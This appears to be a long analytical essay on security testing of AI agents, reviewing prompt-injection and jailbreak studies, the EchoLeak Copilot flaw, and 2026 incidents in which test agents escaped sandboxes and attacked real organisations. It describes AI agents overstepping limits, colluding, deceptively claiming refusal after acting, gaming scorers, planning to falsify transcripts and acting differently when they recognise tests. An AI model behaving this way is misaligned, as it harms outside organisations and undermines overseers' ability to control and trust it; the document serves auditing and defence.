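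Another reason is that published or stolen weights can be run without the system's safeguards. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, reports that in a pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity, despite the guardrails. The article warns that people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, so a release may be impossible to undo. The pilot scored text from models with guardrails in place, so its figure doesn't show how much an unguarded model would reveal, or whether anyone could have used the answers to carry out an attack. Once anyone can download a model, there is no single system to audit, and the tester has to examine the model with its refusals trained out.

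Some dangerous knowledge is in the model's weights. A model that can explain how to make a weapon can give a user that explanation without any tools or permissions. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three layers of control over such abilities: the training data, the model's weights and internal representations, and the surrounding system. Each layer can fail when developers use it alone, so the paper recommends combining them. As in other capability tests, a tester has to switch off the controls in the surrounding system to find out whether the other two layers have worked.

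Model tests are also easy to run and repeat. A tester can send the same thousand prompts to every new version overnight without having to reset mailboxes or reverse payments afterwards. Such tests could catch known faults before release. Sinha and colleagues recount how researchers found a way to extract training data from models and told OpenAI, which patched the weakness, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

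None of this covers the invoice assistant's permissions, which its owner still has to test.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have faced a similar division of labour for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a general-purpose model's abilities and safeguards, mostly without reference to a particular use, and "downstream" for assessing the safety of a product in the setting where people will use it. Its example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot has to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to disable the robot before they start work.

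Car makers have tried to assess components before knowing how they will be used. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a car might have on every wheel, on each front wheel and the rear axle, or only at the rear. They found that analysing all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a general safety certificate for one would have to cover an unmanageable number of cases or give very little information about any of them.

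Context also determines whether a failure rate is acceptable. McDermid and colleagues contrast jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent with safety engineering targets of perhaps one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. They don't conclude that the models are unacceptable, because that depends on how they are used.

They suggest starting downstream analysis from upstream results. Engineers who study hazards in chemical plants use guidewords to help them think of possible failures. An auditor could apply the same words to an upstream finding that a model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents.

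| Guideword | What a hidden instruction might cause |
|---|---|
| Omission | The assistant skips a payment that is due |
| Commission | The assistant makes a payment nobody approved |
| Too much | The assistant pays more than the invoice says |
| Other than | The assistant pays the right amount into the wrong account |

The auditor would then check which of these the assistant's permissions allow. McDermid and colleagues call this way of classifying model failures speculative and say it needs research. Even an imperfect version would make a model's published test results somewhat useful to the owner.

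They also warn about common mode failures, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose the owner adds a second model to check the first one's decisions, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% of attacks would get past both. If they had learned from the same data and missed the same attacks, 10% would get past both, and the second model would add no protection. Each model's own miss rate is 10% in either case, so the tester has to give both models the same attacks and count how many get past both.

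### Whether AI needs its own testers

Sinha and colleagues also answer people who think that AI and ordinary software are so different that they should be tested separately. These people want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounty programmes, with different rules for those who find flaws. They worry that making AI testing follow cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

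Sinha and colleagues' own account gives this view a good deal of support. Programmers can often repair an ordinary flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many well-known AI flaws have no known fix. Researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress against them. It is also hard to find out why a model failed, and testers may need help from chemists, virologists or psychologists to judge its output.

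Sinha and colleagues reply that conventional security has lasting flaws too. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry blocks particular attacks and makes the rest harder to carry out. They accept that AI testing needs special expertise, but want AI testers to work within conventional security teams, or conventional security specialists to work within AI testing teams.

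This seems right for an assistant that can act. There is a strong case for having specialists in language models do the testing, but they can attack a complete assistant as well as a bare model. Separate teams would be more likely to miss the stolen supplier statement, because the fault lay in how the parts worked together. For weapons knowledge in a model's weights, a separate team of chemists and AI researchers could do most of the testing without a network specialist.

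### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement is between people answering different questions. O'Keefe is discussing where to put safeguards, while Brundage and colleagues are discussing what an auditor has to examine. A tester could attack the whole assistant, find that an attack sent in a stranger's email works, and conclude that the best repair is to retrain the model. The two positions are compatible enough that O'Keefe is a listed author of Brundage and colleagues' paper, though listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

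Other disputes disappear once the auditor writes down the claim to be tested.

| Claim | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Even without its refusals, the model can't explain how to make a nerve agent | The model, with its refusals trained out |
| A stranger's email can't get this assistant to pay | The assistant, with its real permissions |
| Outsiders can't copy the model's weights | The developer's storage, staff access and security |
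| An assistant built on a more resistant model will be safer | Disputed |

The last claim is a real point of conflict because it uses a model's results to predict a system's. A buyer who chooses a model by its published security scores assumes that this prediction is correct. The composition results show that it can be wrong, but not how often.

To find out, researchers could put each of several models into each of several realistic assistants. Attackers with the same skill and budget would try to cause the same kinds of harm in each combination, and would also attack each model alone. With two models, M and N, the results might look like this (the figures are invented).

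| Attack success rate | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2% | 10% |
| In assistant 1 | 1% | 5% |
| In assistant 2 | 12% | 6% |

In assistant 1, the surrounding software halves both rates, and an owner who relied on the model test would choose the safer model. In assistant 2, the same approach would lead to the wrong choice, perhaps because M is better at using tools and completes more of the attacks that get through. Owners could choose a model from published scores and spend their own money on testing permissions if most assistants resembled assistant 1, but they would have to test each model inside their own assistant before choosing if many resembled assistant 2.

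The researchers should also report how many models pass when tested alone but fail inside an assistant. This would show whether auditors can safely use a model test to decide which systems need no further testing, which is harder than ranking models. The attackers would also have to be free to adapt to each assistant.

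## What experiments show when a model is connected to tools

Each published experiment makes only part of the comparison needed to show whether tests of a model predict how secure an assistant built on it will be. Some compare a model in a chat window with the same model controlling a browser, others test many models in the same simulated assistants, and one developer reports its models' results with and without safeguards.

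So far, there is some evidence that model tests predict which of several models will resist attacks best inside an assistant, but very little that they predict the assistant's attack success rate. The ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between models, but an auditor who has to say whether the invoice assistant is safe enough needs the rate.

### From the chat window to the browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they control a web browser. Their test suite, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. In one task, the user asks for an email persuading someone to reveal a social security number, and in the browser version the user also gives a recipient's address and the agent can send the email. The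 researchers built copies of 40 websites so that the agents wouldn't harm real people. For the 23 tasks that needed live websites, they watched the agents, ready to intervene.

In the basic comparison they used no jailbreaks and simply asked. Seven of the eight models they tested compare as follows.

| Model | Harmful tasks attempted in chat | Harmful tasks attempted in the browser |
|---|---|---|
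| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 22% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 13% |
| o1-mini | 5% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 74% |

The browser rates were 3 to 22 times higher than the chat rates, so the chat results were useless for estimating them. The chat results were much better for ranking the models, which are in the same order in both columns apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rank correlation is about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orders. Sonnet's different rank may be partly chance, because a difference of one task in 100 is too small to show that it was safer than Opus in chat.

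An agent's input is usually much longer than a chat request, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether length alone made models refuse less often. They put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, and only Gemini complied noticeably more often. They suspect that developers train models to refuse using mostly short conversations and few browser tasks, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

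Some agents also said they refused but continued with the task. When a user asked o1-mini to register a TikTok account with fake personal details, it wrote several refusals but still started to fill in the name. An auditor who searched the transcripts for apologies would have concluded that the safeguards worked.

The chat and browser tasks don't match perfectly, because the browser versions add details such as a recipient. GPT-4o judged the results and made mistakes in both directions, though the researchers thought these were too few to change the main findings. In all the tasks, the user asks for harm. An auditor can therefore use the study to assess the risk of a dishonest employee misusing the invoice assistant, but can learn little from it about a stranger who sends the assistant an email.

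Other researchers have found the same gap. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of malicious requests to agents, applied one jailbreak template to models in chat and as agents. GPT-4o refused 31.8% of the requests in chat but 9.1% as an agent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat but 29.5% as an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises two later experiments. In one, a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the model alone refused all of them. In the other, putting models inside coding agents multiplied the success rate of jailbreaks by 1.6 on average. That multiplier is smaller than BrowserART's, but jailbreaks already work fairly often on a model alone, and a rate that starts at 50% can at most double.

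Reading a web page can be enough to weaken an agent's refusals. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) gave agents harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and had them fetch a web page. The agents complied more often than in the control condition in every category except copyright, where compliance was high either way. The paper also scored how harmful the answers were, counting a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. Among the open-weight Qwen2.5 models, the largest had a much lower average score than the smallest for illegal activities (1.80 versus 3.22), but only a slightly lower one for cybercrime (3.69 versus 3.93).

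Newer models don't necessarily refuse more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. It was also the most likely to help with legitimate security work, so its lower refusal rate may partly be a side effect of refusing fewer honest users.

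### One model inside a sales assistant

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, first alone and then in the middle of an agent's work. For the agent test, they built an assistant that analyses sales for online shops. Of its six agents, one talks to the user, one manages the final report, and four specialise in revenue, products, orders and strategy. The assistant can run Python code and search the web and a store of documents. The researchers asked it four questions in a row, which led to 29 calls to the model, and recorded the model's input at each call.

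They ran three experiments.

1. **The model alone.** They took 50 random requests from HarmBench and kept the 38 that GPT-OSS-20B refused when asked directly. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote an attack for each request, read the reply and revised the attack, for up to four rounds. GPT-4o-mini also scored the replies for harmfulness, and only the top score of 10 counted as success. The attacks achieved 15 of the 38 objectives, or 39.47%. Nine of the successful prompts used role play and six claimed some authority.
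2. **The same prompts in the agent.** They added the 15 successful prompts to the recorded input at each of the 29 points. Depending on the point, between 13% and 87% succeeded, which is 2 to 13 of the 15. Prompts that appeared as a user's message worked 57% of the time on average, those that appeared as the AI's own message 42%, and those that appeared as a tool's output 40%.
3. **New attacks in the agent.** They took 15 of the 23 objectives that had failed against the model alone and attacked again at all 29 points, for up to five rounds each. This time the attacking model could see the agent's recorded context. Some of these objectives now succeeded. The average rate was 46% at points that ended in a tool call and 37% at the others.

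The paper describes the last difference as 24% higher vulnerability in tool-calling contexts. That figure is relative; the absolute gap is nine percentage points.

The experiments by Wicaksono and colleagues do not fully support either of their conclusions: that agents have "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, which do not affect the model alone, and that some attacks that work on the model alone fail against the agent.

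For each objective, the attacker had at most 4 rounds against the model alone but up to 145 against the agent (5 rounds at each of 29 points). If each round had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 8% in 4 rounds and about 95% in 145. An objective could therefore easily fail against the model alone and succeed against the agent even if the agent's context had no effect.

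The averages at individual points are better evidence, because they compare five rounds with four. But the researchers chose the 15 objectives because an attack on the model alone had already failed to achieve them, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. If all 38 objectives were equally hard, an attack that achieved 39% of them in four rounds should achieve about 47% in five. A second attempt on the model alone would then achieve about seven of the 15, a rate at least as high as the 37% to 46% that the researchers found in the agent. Some objectives are harder than others, so a second attempt would probably do worse, and part of the agent's rate may be a real effect. The paper reports no second attempt on the model alone, so the size of that part is unknown.

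The attacks that seemed to work only on the model by itself have a similar problem. The researchers selected those prompts because each had worked once, but a prompt that works once may fail the next time. When the researchers repeated successful attacks at the same points in the agent, the attacks lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness. The 15 prompts might have lost just as much if the researchers had repeated them on the model by itself.

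The experiments also left out most of the agent system. The researchers attached their attacks to recorded steps and scored the text that the model wrote next. They didn't let a live agent act on that text, so the test couldn't show whether a payment would go through or a permission would block it. In effect, they compared the same model with and without an agent's context. They used one small model at low reasoning effort, one assistant, and harms that consist mostly of text. The model that judged the attacks also wrote them.

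The finding that the same prompts did better at some points in the agent's work than at others holds up fairly well. If the true success rate had been 50% everywhere, 15 prompts would usually have produced between 4 and 11 successes at each point, so chance explains some of the spread from 2 to 13, but probably not all of it. Input length didn't explain the differences between points, which fits the Wikipedia test result. An auditor who plants test attacks at only one point could get a badly misleading success rate.

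The paper's ranking of tools is less well supported. It calls handing work to another agent the riskiest operation, with attack success rates of 67% and 60% for two such handovers. But a third handover had a rate of 27%, well below the 51% for running Python code.

### Twenty-two models in the same scenarios

The two studies above compare models with and without tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public competition that tested different models with the same tools. Gray Swan ran it with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In each scenario, an agent had rules to follow, and participants tried to make it commit a specific violation. In one, a medical clerk's assistant could look up 100 patients, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. In another,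 they had to get a sales agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price.

Automated judges assessed the attacks, and experts from the British and American AI institutes ruled on appeals. Just over 3% of the attempts succeeded, but participants got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to cause.

Participants could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read, and the route they used made a large difference.

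| Violation | Direct attacks | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

These rates count successes per session instead of per attempt, so they are higher than the overall rate. A tester who only chatted with the agents would have found it hard to cause prohibited actions and would have missed a route that worked almost nine times as often. The two kinds of attack may have aimed at different violations, so easier goals may explain part of the gap.

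The organisers compared the models' robustness with their scores on a test of difficult science questions and found that more capable models tended to be only slightly more robust, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but quite different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help either. In the later competition on planted instructions, Dziemian and colleagues also found that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. A buyer therefore can't substitute a model's general test scores for its security results.

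Attacks often transferred from one model to another, especially between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some needed little adaptation. One template, in which the attacker only had to replace the harmful request, caused violations in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. An owner who uses a second model to check the first would therefore be wise to pick one from a different developer.

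The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt was enough to cause between 20% and 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough to cause nearly all of them on most models. This held for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

The competition didn't test the models alone, so it can't show how well such a test would have predicted these results. It is also weak evidence about well-designed products, because the rule against opening other patients' records was only a sentence in the assistant's instructions. A real clinic could make the lookup tool accept only the current patient's number.

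### Developers' results by setting

Anthropic measured how much protection its safeguards add for four Claude models that operate a web browser. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and adapted its attacks as it went. Each model's success rate is the share of all the attacks it encountered that succeeded.

| Model | No extra safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
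|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

Changing the safeguards lowered the rate more than changing the model did. Without safeguards, the best model's rate was a little over half the worst model's. The improved safeguards reduced each model's rate to between a fifth and a seventh of what it had been. The old safeguards had barely helped Opus 4.5, so knowing that a product "has safeguards" is of little use without a measurement of how well they work.

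Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model with or without safeguards, so a buyer who looked only at the first column would still have picked the best one. But Haiku 4.5 fell from second place without safeguards to last place with the improved ones. The differences are small, so this change may be due to chance. Even so, it shows how the surrounding software can change a ranking if it stops more of the attacks that work on one model than of those that work on another.

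The kind of work an agent does can matter even more. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists prompt-injection results separately for each setting.

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% | not needed |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | not reported by VentureBeat |
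| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model therefore looks invulnerable or badly exposed, depending on the row. An owner whose agent clicks through an accounting program would be seriously mistaken to rely on the coding result. The safeguards also helped much less here than in the browser test, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The browser figures are shares of individual attacks, while the 78.6% and 57.1% describe whether an attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that they may rest on a small number of scenarios.

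Later models have done better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said that the model's agent safety had improved most in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card.

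This is real progress, but calling the problem "solved" overstates it. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The Decoder also describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, and another company's browser agent may have different tools and no equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and a new attacker may find weaknesses it missed, as American and British government testers did with an earlier Claude model.

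The September results also show why one score can't summarize a model's security. Opus 5.5 still resisted instructions planted by outsiders but refused fewer malicious requests from its users. Resistance to planted instructions matters more to the owner of an invoice assistant that reads strangers' email, while refusal of malicious requests matters more to a company that offers an agent to the public.

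A buyer also has to match the figures to the exact product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of the underlying model alone would give the same result for both products.

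### Failures outside the model

The model is the target in all these experiments. Two cases from real products show how much can depend on the software around it.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and if the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. The attack needed several components to fail or to work in the attacker's favour.

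| Component | Purpose | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Finds company material relevant to a question | Included the outsider's email with the internal material |
| Injection filter | Detects hidden instructions | Missed these instructions |
| Model | Answers from the material it receives | Followed the instructions and put internal data into a web address |
| Link filter | Removes links to outside sites from answers | Missed some forms of link |
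| Chat window | Displays the answer | Requested an image from the address automatically, which sent the data |
| List of permitted sites | Blocks requests to unknown sites | Allowed a Microsoft service that could pass the request on |

A test of the model alone might have shown that it followed instructions in an email, but it couldn't have shown that the data would get out, because that depended on the last three components. The document search had no obvious defect, since employees want Copilot to search their email. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, repaired it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Microsoft could have stopped this theft by closing the gap in the link filter or tightening the list of permitted sites, even if the model had remained just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

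EchoLeak depended on tricking the model, but the other case didn't involve the model. SRLabs' *AI Security*, a page describing the security firm's services, reports on a company's AI assistant that anyone could reach over the internet. Its operator had left on the debug mode of Django, a common web framework. Debug mode shows programmers details of a program's errors and settings, so they should switch it off before the public can reach the program. From there the testers found a path to administrators' credentials, and then to the identity tokens that the assistant used to identify itself to other software. The operator fixed the problem before SRLabs published the case.

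SRLabs examines an assistant's exposed settings first, then its identity and permissions, then the rest of the application, and the model last. This case ended at the second stage, so a more resistant model would not have protected anything. The firm says that ordinary flaws have been the easiest way into the AI deployments it has tested, but it gives no count, and it sells the kind of testing that finds them. It also warns that this is "one case, not a population" and that it has not yet produced a study of how common such flaws are. The case doesn't show how often an auditor should expect an exposed debug page, but checking for one takes minutes.

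## How realistic the test environment must be

SRLabs found the exposed debug page on an assistant that was already online. A tester working on a fresh copy with debug mode off would have missed it. But attacking a live assistant may send real emails and move real money, so an auditor has to decide how real the tools in a test should be. There are three main choices.

| Environment | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main risk |
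|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Whether the model attempts a harmful action, over thousands of repeatable runs | Faults in software and settings that the builders didn't copy | A misleading result |
| Isolated replica with false data | How the owner's own software, tools and permissions work together | Live settings, outside services and the reactions of staff | A connection that somebody forgot to close |
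| Live product | Whether an attack works on the system people use | Attacks that are too dangerous or too numerous to try | Real losses, including to people who never agreed to the test |

### Building a simulated service

The simplest simulated tool returns fixed text. For example, a simulated payment tool could reply "payment sent" to every request, which is enough to show that the model tried to pay a thief. But if the simulated supplier records never change, a tester can't follow an attack that changes a supplier's bank details in one step and pays the new account in the next.

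In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Each has its own database, keeps track of changes, and imitates the screens and tools of the original. A test of the invoice assistant on such a platform would run roughly as follows.

1. The tester loads a saved starting state, with certain emails in the mailbox and a certain balance in the account.
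2. The tester plants an attack in an email, in a tool's description, or in a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job.
3. The tester gives the assistant an ordinary request, such as paying this week's invoices.
4. The assistant works through the request, and each action changes what it sees next.
5. A checking program inspects the final state of the services to see whether, for example, an unauthorised payment went through.
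6. The tester restores the starting state and runs the test again.

The fifth step does not rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common toolkits, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their final message. A grader that read only that message would have passed them. The collection also includes harmless tasks, so an agent can't score well on everything by refusing every request.

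Attacks planted by outsiders succeeded 55.7% of the time on agents built with Google's toolkit, and about 25% of the time on Claude Code, the most resistant agent. Chen and colleagues developed these attacks against a stand-in agent, so an attacker who studied a particular agent might succeed more often. In a real company, defences outside the agent might stop some of the attacks.

Chen and colleagues expect results to carry over to real services because the copies closely resemble them. That is plausible for the model's choices, since the model is given much the same screens and tools, but less plausible for what happens after the model acts. EchoLeak, for example, depended on Copilot's chat window loading an image automatically. A simulated chat window without that behaviour would have shown a broken link, and the tester would have recorded no leak.

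A replica of the company's assistant would include details like this because it runs the owner's own software. The auditor would fill the replica with invented suppliers and connect it to a payment service in test mode, but it would still have the leftover tool for raising the payment limit.

Credentials are harder to copy. The assistant has a token that opens every mailbox in the company. Copying the token into the replica would let the model under test reach real mail, but replacing it with a harmless one would remove the fault. The auditor therefore has to inspect the live system's tokens separately, without letting the model use them.

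Some questions can only be answered on the live product, such as whether the bank's fraud checks would stop a payment or whether an employee would notice it. The auditor can reduce the risk by using an invented supplier, a bank account the testers control and a one-dollar payment, while an employee watches. But nobody should try hundreds of untested attacks this way. It is safer to look for attacks in a simulation, repeat the successful ones in a replica, and confirm a few on the live product.

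### Misconfiguration, permission and escape

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests meant to affect only simulated targets. The agents escaped the test environments in different ways, and each requires a different remedy.

| Tests | What they were meant to allow | What the environment permitted | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of several developers' models | Attacks on a simulated network, without internet access | Open internet access, by mistake | Models broke into real organisations' systems | Misconfiguration |
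| AISI's tests of seven models | Attacks on a simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Open internet access, on purpose | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Permission that was too broad |
| OpenAI's internal tests | Attacks on test software and installation of software packages, without internet access | Package installation through a shared service with undiscovered flaws | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Escape |

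Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs, which Anthropic began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In six of the runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved the environment of Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers.

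In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

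OpenAI reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website whose name matched Irregular's fictional target. Meta disclosed a similar breach, which a spokesperson described as exactly the same problem with the environment, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says that the disclosures are not "materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. The article also notes that Irregular gave no total count.

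Models attacked that company because of the matching name, but they could reach it only because the test machines were online. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. Better names would not have prevented the other two incidents that Anthropic found.

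AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they weren't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

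Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages aren't reliable estimates of typical rates, because one bad run could cause others. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token that another company's agent had left in public. Some prompts also contained an error that made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, although agents broke the rules in some correctly configured runs too.

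### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents could install packages through a service inside OpenAI's network, and they found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet.

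Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even a fully patched service would have let agents in different tests communicate, because it let users leave things where other users could see them.

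METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out the answers by cheating. They thought the scorer would also check how they got the answers, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on this investigation. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that every important redaction was mentioned. The main events are well supported because OpenAI's own investigation also found them, but the exact counts are less certain.

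Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three later incidents, in October 2026, in which agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's live site and impersonated staff. The agents did not access any private data.

### When a model recognises the test

A tester could avoid these dangers by using an obviously artificial environment, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of its test runs as tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* in those runs and at rate *b* in the others. The tester will observe

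*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 20% of the others, the tester will see it misbehave in 4% of runs. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate could be 20%. The error can also go the other way. A model that treats tests as having no real consequences might misbehave in 30% of the runs it recognises and in only 2% of the others. The tester would then see a rate of about 24%, when the rate in real use could be 2%.

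Anthropic's incidents show how much a model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect its behavior. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, and published the software on the real internet.

Recognising that a target is real doesn't necessarily stop a model. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but continued the attack. The unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

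OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested and acted on guesses about how the test would be scored. METR found that they had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Making the simulated company more realistic would not be enough for agents like these, because they could still look for signs of the scorer.

The software around a model can also change its behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions. The instructions might have restrained the model, or the setting might have looked more like real use, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Either way, a rate measured in a bare test harness could be a very poor estimate of the rate in a product.

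An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same task with and without clues that it is one. If the misbehaviour rate barely changes, recognition probably doesn't explain the result. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Replaying an assistant's past work, as OpenAI did with its own coding tasks, removes many artificial details.

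Removing clues that reveal a test can make it more dangerous. Website names ending in ".test" are safe because they never lead to a real site on the public internet, but they show that the scenario is a test. A realistic name is safe only while the test environment stays isolated and nobody outside the test owns the name. Irregular points out that somebody can register a matching name after the testers design the scenario. Testers could register the name first, so that an agent that escaped and looked for its target would reach a site they control.

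### Whether connected tests should continue

The disagreement is mostly about connecting tests to the internet, since agents can use tools without it. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in October the company resumed training its most advanced models without internet access, after an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had kept connections to a few services for purposes such as logging and authentication, and had set other agents to attack them. Those agents found vulnerabilities that gave limited internet access in almost all of the services.

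OpenAI's decision doesn't cover audits, but its finding is a strong argument for restricting them too. A test environment described as offline may still have connections for logs, logins and software packages, and a capable model may use any of these to get out. The people whose systems it then reaches haven't agreed to take part. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

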